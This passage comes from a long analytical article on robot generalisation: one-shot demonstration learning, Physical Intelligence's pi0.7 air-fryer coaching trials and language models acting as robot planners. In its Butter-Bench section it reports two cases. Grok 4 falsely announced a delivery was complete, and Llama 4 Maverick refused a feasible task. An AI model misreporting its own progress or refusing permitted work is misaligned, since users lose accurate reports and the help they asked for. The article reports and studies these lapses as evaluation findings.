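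Earlier robots also fell back on old tasks, much as the arms in LIBERO did. NVIDIA found that the first version of GR00T N1 generalised only weakly to new verbs and tended to repeat tasks it had learned. To address this, the company generated artificial robot data for 12 new verbs and added it to the pretraining data. The model then had some success with those verbs, but it had now been trained on examples of them.

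Showing the robot the new task once is an easier way to supply an example. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Science Robotics, 2025), Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks this way. A person demonstrated each task once, which took less than 24 hours in total.

The system splits a task into positioning the gripper and manipulating the object. It finds the stored demonstration that best matches the instruction and the object's shape. It then works out how the object's position differs from that in the demonstration, moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point, and repeats the recorded movement from there. If a mug is turned 30 degrees from its position in the demonstration, the system rotates the whole movement by 30 degrees.

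In 2,200 real trials, the arm succeeded about 78% of the time with objects from the demonstrations and about 68% with new objects of similar kinds. In a separate comparison, splitting up the task made learning about ten times as efficient as ordinary behaviour cloning when there were fewer than ten demonstrations per task. These results are easier to trust than the company reports because they come from a peer-reviewed journal and a large number of trials.

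Like CHEF, the system starts from the closest case in its memory, but it adapts the position of an old movement, whereas CHEF could change the steps of a recipe. If a jar lid sticks halfway, replaying the recording won't loosen it. Each of the thousand tasks also had its own demonstration, so the arm has no suitable movement to repeat when a new task resembles none of them.

GEN-1.5 uses demonstrations more flexibly. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* explains that the model keeps 30 seconds of camera images, movements and other sensor data in its memory. A user adds one demonstration to this memory, recorded by a person with hand-held grippers or by the robot, and the model attempts the task straight away without further training. It keeps reacting to new camera images as it works, so it doesn't have to repeat the demonstrated movement exactly.

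The average success rate was 59% over ten tasks, which included opening jars, handling zips and taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training steps on five minutes of data, about 50 demonstrations, raised it to 83%. Generalist AI calls the tasks simple and short, and concedes that skills from a single demonstration are more brittle than those from fine-tuning. Its text doesn't give the number of attempts or report any outside test. The company reports a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% but doesn't explain whether this is variation between tasks or between repeated runs.

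It is harder to tell how new the tasks were. Generalist AI didn't deliberately include them in the pretraining data, but it also prompted the model without regard to what that data contained. GEN-1.5 had trained for more than eight months on recordings from places such as homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open jars. The company itself describes the quick learning as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows", and notes in support that the ten training steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%.

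Better evidence that a robot can do something new comes from a model that had five minutes of training on brushing a block into a bowl. The robot swept with a banana when it was given one instead of the brush, and when it was given a dustpan, it lifted the block with it and tipped the block into the bowl. Generalist AI searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing very similar. A search of descriptions can miss things that nobody described, and the company gives no success rate for the dustpan. Still, the robot changed its method while keeping to the task's purpose, which none of the LIBERO tests showed an arm doing.

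In another example, the memory held one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it. These were enough for the robot to do both in a row, adding movements between them that neither demonstration contained. π0.5 usually failed at this kind of combination in Xu and colleagues' trials, but this example again has no success rate.

Generalist AI also found that improvisation was stronger after fewer fine-tuning steps. Its explanation is that a lightly fine-tuned model can still draw on the wide range of behaviour from pretraining. If so, some of the rigidity models show on LIBERO may come from the fine-tuning that makes them good at the test. The drawback is that models may also do things nobody requested. Some that had learned only to put one block in one bowl began sorting blocks by colour.

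Even a robot that learns perfectly from one demonstration needs someone nearby who can demonstrate the task. The customer who orders shakshuka from the robot chef probably can't cook it, but may be able to describe it. Physical Intelligence tried spoken instructions of that kind when its π0.7 model had trouble with an air fryer.

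## A kitchen robot asked to use an air fryer it had hardly seen

The air fryer test was one of many trials of π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. A mobile robot with two arms had to load a sweet potato into the fryer. When the researchers only asked it to do this, the robot did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and roughly as well when a planner trained on that person's instructions gave the steps instead.

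Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) write in *π0.7* that earlier VLAs couldn't do new tasks, and often struggled even with instructions from their own training unless engineers fine-tuned them for each one. To fix this, the researchers gave their model much more information about each training example than a short instruction.

### From a request to a movement

π0.7 itself is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a vision-language model that started as Google's Gemma 3. A smaller action expert, with 860 million parameters, produces 50 tiny movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the next batch replaces the rest. Most of the robots make 50 such movements a second, so the model responds to new camera images two or three times a second. It also receives a few images from the preceding seconds as a short memory.

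A second network, the higher-level policy, generates the next sub-step from the task, the camera images and the sub-steps so far. For the task "clean the kitchen", it might produce "open the fridge door". In coaching, a person gives the sub-steps instead.

A third network uses the current camera views and the named sub-step to generate images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, from the front and from the cameras on the robot's wrists. Ai and colleagues call these subgoal images. The network has 14 billion parameters and started as BAGEL, an existing model that generates and edits images. The words "open the fridge door" don't specify where the gripper should hold the handle, but a picture can show it. The system makes new images whenever the sub-step changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four powerful graphics processors, and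 the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

Generated images contain errors that real ones don't, so the team trained π0.7 on both kinds. They also left out parts of the prompt at random during training so that the model could work without them. The robot can run with or without subgoal images, and the team compared the two in trials.

### Labels that make poor attempts useful

Behaviour cloning copies clumsy movements as readily as good ones, so developers often throw away recordings that contain them. Ai and colleagues kept many of these recordings, along with failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work, and labelled each one. One label gives the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps. People supplied two more, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark showing whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording.

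Suppose half the recorded shirts end up neat, with a quality score of 5, and half end up crumpled, with a score of 2. A policy that fits this data well without labels will crumple about half its shirts. With labels, it can learn which kind of fold goes with each score. When the robot runs, the system always sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that is fast for that task. The recordings of crumpled shirts can still help because they show the model situations that a careful demonstrator would never get into.

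On difficult tasks, the team also exaggerated the effect of the labels with a method called classifier-free guidance. In effect, it weights each possible movement roughly in proportion to

$$\pi(a \mid o, C)\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid o, C)}{\pi(a \mid o, C_0)}\right]^{\beta}$$

Here $a$ is the movement, $o$ is what the robot has recently observed, $C$ is the full prompt, and $C_0$ is the same prompt without the labels. $\beta$ sets the strength, and the team used values from 1.3 to 2.2. Suppose a robot can grasp a sleeve well or badly, and the good grasp has probability 0.6 with the labels and 0.5 without them. With $\beta = 1.7$, the weights are about 0.82 for the good grasp and 0.27 for the bad one. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the good grasp a probability of about 0.75.

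The team tested the labels by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, four with labels and four without. Within each group, the models learned from the best 30% of the recordings, the best 50%, the best 80% or all of them. Adding more recordings lowered their average quality, but the models with labels still improved, while those without could get worse. This is good evidence that labels let developers use data of mixed quality, although folding laundry was a familiar task for all eight models.

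With the labels, the single π0.7 model matched specialist models that the company had trained separately to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. It was also faster than they were at folding the hardest laundry and building boxes. Its training data included recordings of those specialists, so it had good examples to learn from.

### Loading a sweet potato in three stages

Asked only to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish it, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). The paper goes further and says that simply asking for a long new task of this kind would not work. Such tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes.

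In the second stage, a person gave the robot instructions one at a time. Ai and colleagues list five: grasp the fryer's handle with the left hand, open the fryer with the left hand, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it into the fryer, and close the fryer.

The robot earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. It earned nothing for switching the fryer on, so the test measured loading a potato, although the paper also describes the task as cooking one. The team reports the share of points earned, which it calls task progress. A robot that did everything except close the fryer would get 75%, but most people would count that as a failure.

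Two other appliance tasks used the same method. In one, the robot had to tip eight imitation fries out of an air fryer onto a plate, and in the other, it had to toast half a bagel, which included turning the knob on a toaster oven and fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet. With coaching, π0.7 got much further on all three tasks than π0.5 and π0.6, which did very poorly. Subgoal images improved π0.7's results further. Across the paper's trials, success rates were between 60% and 80% on new tasks and on familiar tasks with a new robot, and often above 90% on other familiar tasks.

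For the third stage, the researchers fine-tuned the higher-level policy on the coach's instructions. Each training example paired the task, the camera images and the instructions so far with the coach's next instruction. Nobody had to record any new arm movements. In tests on the three appliance tasks and two others, the robot did about as well with the fine-tuned higher-level policy as it had with a live coach.

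This could make new tasks much easier to teach. A demonstration usually requires someone to steer the robot's arms, which takes equipment and practice, while a coach only has to describe the next step. But by the third stage the task was no longer new to the planner, which had learned from people coaching the robot through it. The planner could do well by memorising five instructions and when to move from one to the next. Testing it on a fryer with a lid on top instead of a drawer would help show whether it had learned more than that.

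### Where the rise from 5% to 95% comes from

Several press accounts report that success with the air fryer rose from 5% to 95%. These figures are not in the paper but come from an interview that Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, gave to TechCrunch. BusinessGhana reprinted TechCrunch's report as *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. Shi said the success rate in an early air fryer experiment rose after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task to the model. Her point was that the fault sometimes lies with the researchers and their prompts.

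The story changed as other outlets retold it. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) presents the two figures as success rates without and with human guidance, which makes them sound like the first two stages of the main experiment. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* attributes the account of the rewording to another researcher, Ashwin Balakrishna, and says the better prompt spelled out each step separately. Shi, as quoted, doesn't say what either prompt was or how many attempts the percentages are based on.

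This is a recollection of an early experiment, so it is much weaker evidence than the trials in the paper. If it is accurate, though, the model could already make the necessary movements, because rewording a prompt does not change the model, and success can depend heavily on phrasing. The researchers could try many phrasings and keep the best one, but someone using the robot at home would probably give up after a few. Older models may also need different phrasing from π0.7, so comparing them is fair only if the researchers put as much effort into the prompts for each.

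### How new was the air fryer?

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for anything that could have taught the robot about air fryers. It lists two recordings from a home, one labelled as pushing the basket into the fryer and the other as putting the basket at the left-hand end of the counter. The company describes both as a robot closing an air fryer, although the second label doesn't seem to describe that. It also lists data from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings made with a different kind of arm, called a Franka.

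TechCrunch's article, in the version BusinessGhana carries, instead reports only two relevant recordings in total, one of a robot pushing a fryer closed and one from a public dataset in which another robot put a plastic bottle inside one. Exame describes both as if they showed what the new model could do.

The company describes the recordings it found as quite different from what its robot did in the experiment. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* objects that the DROID clip, in which the Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts the bottle in, is structurally very close to the test. Together with the recordings of a fryer being closed, the clip covers three of the four scored steps. The fourth is picking up a sweet potato, and a household robot has plenty of practice at picking things up.

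The experiment still tested compositional generalisation, because the successful robot had a different body from the one in the DROID clip, stood in an unfamiliar kitchen and had to put the steps together. Its success is weaker evidence that it could work out how to use an appliance with no counterpart in its training data.

The dataset may also contain relevant recordings beyond the known ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is too large and varied for anyone to be sure which tasks are new. A similar action could appear under another label, or in the background of another task. According to the paper, similar appliances also appeared in videos of people. Tests of large language models have the same difficulty.

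The team replies that "remixing" skills from other situations is the essence of compositional generalisation. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new mixture of old parts, as long as people can ask for a task without first collecting data for it.

That is a good answer for a customer whose robot has already put the potato in the fryer, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to buy the robot, because success with one appliance is then weak evidence that it can use another. If the robot needs a recording of something similar, it may fail on an appliance that looks no harder to a person. Shi told TechCrunch that it is very hard to trace where the model's knowledge comes from or to predict where it will fail.

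Researchers could learn more by retraining the model without recordings that show air fryers and repeating the test. This would be expensive, and the vision-language model would still have learned about air fryers from the web. They could also build an appliance for the test, with a catch and a tray that work differently from those on any appliance sold in shops, and have another team keep it secret until the test begins.

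### Short new tasks and varied training data

π0.7 did well on some new tasks with only a written instruction and no coaching. Ai and colleagues asked it to press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a rice cooker, wipe objects such as a ruler and a pair of headphones, and spin objects such as a desk fan and a set of gears. They had not collected robot data for any of these tasks. Adding subgoal images to the instruction made little difference.

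Balakrishna told TechCrunch that he could usually guess what a model could do because he knew what was in its data. Then he bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to turn a gear, and was surprised when it did. His surprise is some evidence that the task was new to the robot, since he is well placed to judge, but he can't have watched every recording.

The team used several of these tasks to measure the value of varied data. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. The first version did substantially worse than both the second version and the full model on every task they tested.

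Lin and colleagues had found that recordings from more places helped a robot do a familiar task somewhere new. This comparison extends the finding from places to tasks, but it can't completely separate the effect of variety from the effect of relevance. A collection of many different tasks is more likely to include something close to wiping headphones, so removing it may take away a few very useful recordings along with the variety. The team could separate the two effects by removing an equally relevant set of recordings that all show the same task.

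### Putting the rubbish in the dish bin

The arms in LIBERO often repeated a familiar task when the instruction asked for another. Ai and colleagues looked for the same fault by reversing two tasks from their own training data. In the first task, the robot cleared a table by putting rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in the dish bin. For the test, it had to put seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. In the second task, the robot had always moved food from the fridge to the microwave, and now it had to move a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge.

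π0.7 did much better on both tasks than π0.5 and π0.6. For the microwave task it needed subgoal images. The team's explanation is that the image model learned from large numbers of pictures on the web, so it could generate an image of food going into a fridge even though the robot data never showed this. The images then give the policy a target that doesn't match its habit.

The microwave task's scoring makes part of this result harder to interpret. Four of the six points are for opening and closing the microwave and the fridge, and only two are for moving the food. A robot could therefore score 67% by opening and closing both doors without moving the plate. The bin task doesn't have this problem, because each item earns a point only if it ends up in the bin named in the instruction.

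Other trials used requests that were unusual but did not go against habit. On a crowded desk, all three models could follow simple instructions such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 was clearly better than the other two at following less direct instructions, such as to pick up the fruit on the largest plate or the object a person would use to eat soup. Subgoal images helped again. In Fang and colleagues' tests, such requests had misled the models when a distracting object was present.

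The team also tested the robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, giving them sequences of three to six instructions for chores such as tidying and wiping up spills. π0.7 again followed a larger share of the instructions than the older models did. These trials combined new surroundings with varied requests, so they come closer than LIBERO to what a robot would face in a home.

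### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

A task can also be new because the robot has a different body. Most of the company's folding data came from a small robot with two light arms. The researchers asked π0.7 to fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and designed for industry. The model had been trained on other tasks with those arms, but not on folding laundry with them.

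For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. Each made three attempts with no warm-up.

| | Share of points earned | Shirts folded successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

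A shirt counted as a success only if it earned all six points, three for the folds and three for neatness. The operators made 30 attempts, which is too few to establish a close match, because an 80% success rate would then be compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. (Thirty attempts also can't give exactly 80.6%, though 25 successes out of 31 would, so one of the reported numbers may be slightly off.) The operators were also working by remote control, and most could presumably fold a shirt by hand every time.

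Even so, it is impressive that the robot did this at all, because it could not simply replay the smaller robot's movements. Operators of the smaller robot often tilt the gripper and pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the arms' position better. Subgoal images improved the results significantly. Ai and colleagues suggest that the image model can show what a sensible grasp looks like with the new arms.

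π0.7 was less of an advance on simpler transfers between robots. All the models did well at setting a table on a robot that had no data for the task, after learning it from several other kinds of robot. π0.6 also did fairly well when the researchers moved tasks such as putting a pouch in a backpack from the UR5e arms to the smaller robot. π0.7 had its clearest advantage when the robots' bodies differed most, such as when a single UR5e arm had to put shirts in a bag after the model had learned the task from a two-armed robot.

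In that last example, the smaller robot had used one arm to hold the bag open while the other put the shirt in. The UR5e arm reached in from above, without a second arm to hold the bag. The paper describes this as a strategy the model discovered, though a single arm could not have copied the original two-arm method.

### Tests outside the company

Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, scored the attempts and compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models. That comparison helps measure progress, but not how π0.7 ranks against other companies' robots. Clubic notes that there was no common method for checking the results independently, since every team uses its own conditions and definition of success. Levine, a co-founder, expected a different criticism when he spoke to TechCrunch: that the tasks are boring. He replied that generalisation is less dramatic than a backflip but more useful.

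The team published its scoring rules, kept recordings of the models' own attempts at the generalisation tests out of the training data, and reported that the models succeed less often at new tasks than at familiar ones. These steps do not replace a trial in which someone outside the team picks the appliance.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* that developers could apply to upload their own data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. Late that month, π0.7 was still the newest model in the company's list of announcements. Developers who fine-tune a model for a warehouse will learn how quickly it adapts to their task. But to repeat the air fryer experiment, they would have to give the model a task that neither they nor the company had trained it on, and report the failures too.

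### The coach supplied the plan

The coach, not the robot, worked out how to load the air fryer. This person broke the task into steps, put them in order and chose which hand to use. The coach therefore did the third step of fallback reasoning, which is planning from the purpose of a task. Levine told TechCrunch that a user can't just tell the robot to make toast, but that if someone walks it through the steps, "it actually tends to work pretty well".

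The coach also did much of the checking, because a person who sees that the potato has missed the drawer can repeat the last instruction instead of going on to the next. The robot didn't have to notice that the task was unfamiliar or ask for coaching, because the researchers had decided to provide it.

The robot had to turn each instruction into suitable movements in a scene it had never been in. Coaching alone was not enough for this, since the older models were coached too and still did very poorly. In the third stage, the trained planner also took over deciding when to move on, but only for tasks that people had already coached.

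Physical Intelligence suggests that future models might think through possible ways to do a new task, try one and revise the plan based on the result. The Decoder points out that π0.7 does not yet do this by itself, but a person or another system could do the planning. A general language model could write the coach's five instructions, since the web is full of advice on air fryers. It would be harder for the language model to tell whether the potato had actually gone into the air fryer.

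## Language models as planners for robots

Engineers let a general language model direct a robot by connecting the model to a set of skills, which are separate programs that each carry out one kind of action, such as grasping an object or opening a drawer. The model chooses a skill and what to use it on, the program moves the robot, and the model then receives new camera images and chooses again.

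*Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) includes the instructions for one such planner, which directs a humanoid robot in home navigation tests. The instructions list about ten permitted actions, including speaking, going to a named place, switching lights and searching the web, but not picking things up. The model has to choose exactly one action, wait for the result and plan again.

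The arrangement goes back to SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022 (Understanding Robots, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). For each skill on its list, SayCan multiplied a language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be next by an estimate of how likely it was to succeed from where the robot stood. For example, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success because the sponge is out of reach, while "go to the sink" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The robot would go to the sink first, because 0.27 is higher than 0.06.

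A planner of this kind is less likely to ignore its instructions than the robot arms in LIBERO were, because it hasn't had their narrow training. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which a language model writes programs to control a robot. Its developers report that it handled reworded instructions on LIBERO-PRO much better than π0.5, but did only about as well when objects moved.

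### HomeBody in an unfamiliar kitchen

In autumn 2026 a team from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology showed HomeBody, a system in which GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. OpenAI released Astra that September as a general model, mainly for using computers.

According to Berliner Zeitung, the team first tells the robot that it is a kitchen robot and should explore the room. Astra decides where to look, while cameras and a laser scanner measure the surroundings. From this data, the system builds a simulated copy of the kitchen, which serves as its memory, so Astra can still look up where a drawer is after the robot turns away from it.

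In the first of two tasks, the robot had to gather bags of coffee on the kitchen island and throw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the second, a person said they had forgotten their medication and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out the bad carton on the way. Nobody told the robot where the tablets were, so the system searched its stored images and found the drawer. The robot opened it with its right hand, gave the person the tablets and binned the carton with its left.

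HomeBody has five skills, including grasping and opening a drawer. Astra specifies what the robot should do and where, and a gaming laptop calculates how the arm should move, with no VLA between them. The team needed no training data from this kitchen. The kitchen was new, and the order of the steps presumably was too, but HomeBody already had the five skills.

When the hand closes on nothing, the robot tries a different grasp or moves to a new position. If that doesn't help, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. Retries matter a great deal in long chores. If a chore takes 25 actions and each works 94% of the time, the robot would finish the chore about 21% of the time without retries, and about 91% of the time with one retry for each failed action. These figures assume that the robot detects every failure, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that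 the failure did no damage. These assumptions usually hold for a missed grasp, but not when the robot drops an egg and breaks it.

The team acknowledges that Astra runs on remote computers and takes time to respond, so the robot stands still between actions. The team also says that the robot's finger motors overheat with long use and that building the simulated kitchen takes time and money. Much of the waiting is not visible in the videos because they are sped up. Berliner Zeitung notes that the drawer sequence runs at up to 14 times normal speed, and Heute's *KI-Roboter räumt selbstständig die Küche auf* reports that parts of the tidying video run at 50 times normal speed.

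So far the team has demonstrated two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and it has announced but not released the code. The demonstrations show that the system can work, but two tasks are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Passing the butter

When a robot fails at a chore, either the planner or the skills could be at fault. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planners separately by using a small wheeled robot with no arms, whose skills are so simple that they rarely limit the result. The language model had to bring someone butter, and it could drive and turn the robot, send it to a point on a map, take photos and exchange messages with people.

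The researchers divided the job into five parts and also tested the whole delivery. Each of six models tried all six tasks five times, so the best model's overall score of 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts. Three people used a web page to control the same robot, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building. They averaged 95%. The table gives success rates in per cent.

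| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
| Split a long route into stages of at most 4 metres | 40 | 20 | 100 |
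| Whole delivery in 15 minutes | 40 | 27 | 100 |

The models did worst on the tasks that involved other people. None of them noticed that the user was missing from the place marked on the map, which is the first step of fallback reasoning. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked at its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. (One of the three human operators failed that task too.)

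The scores overstate how well the models planned routes. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five trials, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because repeated failed attempts could move the robot round the corner by accident.

They also found models that misjudged the robot's body. A model tried to take the wheeled robot down a flight of stairs. Once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, it avoided stairs, but they point out that nobody can list every physical limit in advance. In another case, while trying to warn people about some stairs, the model drove the robot closer for a photo and the robot went over the edge. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and refused to fetch butter because the robot had no arms, although the robot only had to carry it.

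These models were from 2025. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The models steered a simulated four-legged robot using a walking program that engineers had already trained. They could do simple navigation tasks, but usually failed when they had to keep track of where the robot was over a long route. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed one loop of an office corridor. In the simulator, adding a compass reading helped every model they tried it with, while most extra views of the scene helped little.

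A planner can recognise an obstacle and still misjudge whether the robot's body will clear it. In one of the real trials, the researchers had drawn a mark in the centre of the camera image. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin ahead, reasoned that it was out of the way because it was to the left of the mark, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

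Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks did not involve finding or waiting for a person, so they don't show whether newer models would do better on the parts of Butter-Bench where the 2025 models did worst.

### When the skill is missing

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated G1 humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The models wrote programs to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced, and they had five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. But none of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack.

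Grasping was the main problem. The models avoided it when lifting a box onto a shelf. In every successful attempt, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. This was sensible given the purpose of the task, which was only to get the box onto the shelf, but most items can't be loaded into a dishwasher that way. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

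A planner that can only choose from HomeBody's five skills can't add new ones. Other set-ups let the language model control the gripper's position directly, so it can attempt movements nobody has programmed. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, has tested this with two robot arms. Berliner Zeitung, citing another outlet, reported that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in eight. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only two of 20 attempts. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had managed the bowl task 5% of the time, Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots.

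Progress on the easy task was therefore very fast, but it doesn't extend to all manual tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on eight kinds of real robot, without demonstrations or ready-made skills such as picking and placing. People gave Astra written notes about each robot's limits and sometimes about where to grasp. Astra moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials and folded cloth with one arm in two of four. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots.

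Some of these failures happened because the robot couldn't see what it needed to. On a robot with one arm, Astra couldn't put a flower in a vase because the wrist camera pointed straight down the stem and never showed the mouth of the vase. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth, then inserted the flower. Human operators usually watch from where they are standing, so their demonstrations rarely include moving an arm to get a better view, and a policy that copies those demonstrations has little chance to learn to do so.

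A language model can also save a movement it has worked out and use it again. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), the model wrote, without being asked, a routine that moved the robot, checked the camera image and corrected the movement. The researchers turned this into reusable skills and tested them. So a planner with the right access can add to its own list of skills. This should be easiest for movements that a program can describe and a camera can check, such as lining a gripper up with an object. It may be much harder when success depends on how firmly the fingers press.

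The controls a model is given can make a large difference to its performance. In another Robocurve test described by Laurente-Ticong, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With tools that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, with a median time of four minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts each is a small sample, but if the two sets of controls were equally good, a difference in success rate this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

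### Ordering shakshuka from a robot with five skills

Suppose the robot chef works like HomeBody. Its planner is a language model, and its five skills are going to a place, grasping an object, putting it down, opening a drawer or door, and handing something to a person.

The model can handle the order itself. It can write a recipe for shakshuka and use a carton of passata if the cupboard has no tinned tomatoes.

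The robot can then fetch the ingredients, provided its memory is correct. The simulated kitchen contains only what the cameras recorded, so if nobody opened the fridge during exploration, the planner has to send the robot to look for the eggs. If the cameras did record the eggs but someone has since moved them, the robot will go to the wrong shelf first.

The robot cannot cut the onion because none of its five skills cuts anything. The planner could use frozen chopped onion or leave it out. The egg is harder to work around. The robot can grasp an egg and put it down, but the skill for putting things down should avoid breaking them, and no sequence of the five skills opens an egg over a pan. A good planner would recognise this and tell the customer before heating the sauce, rather than discover it after the robot has picked up the egg.

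Engineers could add a skill for cracking eggs. HomeBody's developers say that new skills can be plugged into the same interface, and Astra can then combine them with the old ones. Astra could use an egg-cracking program built for omelettes to make shakshuka without any shakshuka demonstrations, which is the main attraction of separating the planner from the skills. But the name "crack egg" contains little information about how the program works. If the program drops the egg from a height that is fine for an omelette, the yolk may break in the shallow sauce. The planner needs to be given such conditions or learn them from failed attempts.

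The language model also has to judge correctly what the robot's body can do. A pan full of sauce may be too heavy for one hand, but Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BiManiBench* that most tests of language models in robotics use a single arm. They give lifting a heavy pot as an example of a task that requires two arms to coordinate in space and time.

Even if the robot had all the skills it needed to make shakshuka, the sauce would keep cooking while the planner worked out the next step. Eggs in hot sauce set in minutes, but on a real G1, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single trial of picking up and dropping an object took over an hour. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that in simulated tests where the world kept running, Astra's observations could be out of date by the time the robot acted. A program without a language model could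 monitor the pan and lower the heat, but someone would have to build it.

The last weak point is checking the result. In one simulated task, Astra had to hang a mug on a peg. It inferred that the mug was hanging because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. Egg white under a layer of sauce is harder to judge from above than a mug on a peg. If the robot can shake a pan, the planner might have it do so gently to check the egg, as a human cook would.

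### The case for a single trained model

Many roboticists regard the division as a stopgap. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) presents one such system and explains that it must combine specialised modules because current robot models still struggle with broad instructions. The modules have different interfaces and fail in different ways. Its developers want future robot models to offer actions that correspond more closely to language and are easier to combine.

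A single model could also adapt a movement to its purpose. With separate skills, "grasp egg" runs the same program whether the robot is about to crack the egg or put it back in the fridge, unless the planner can give the skill more information than its name. A single model has access to the whole task and can choose a grip that suits the next step. That access can also hurt performance. Fang and colleagues found that changing the destination made some models worse at picking up the same object.

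Generalist AI's chief executive, Pete Florence, thinks training on physical data is starting to produce generalisation of its own. He told Understanding Robots that people had suspected all the generalisation came from the language model, with robot data as a thin layer on top, and that GEN-1.5's results were removing that worry. When the company asked GEN-1.5 to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it took the paper off first without being told to. Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could do the same thing when controlling a robot directly, but took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

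Size explains much of the difference in speed. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement. The 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, an early VLA from Google, could issue only one to three commands a second. Outsiders estimate that Astra has trillions of parameters. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually reason and move well. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts slowly, is too large to run on the robot and needs an internet connection. π0.7 falls between these two views, with a planner trained specifically for its robot.

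Experiments by Berman and colleagues give the critics of the division some support. They had language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct on LIBERO. A model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On the familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models overall, lost points by overruling it too often. The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed. Several language models had some success on these, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share.

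*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compared several ways of combining Astra with π0.5 on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks for robot arms. The researchers had already fine-tuned π0.5 on RoboDojo. They estimate that tokens, the pieces of text and images a language model processes, cost about a dollar per million.

| Arrangement | Success (%) | Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
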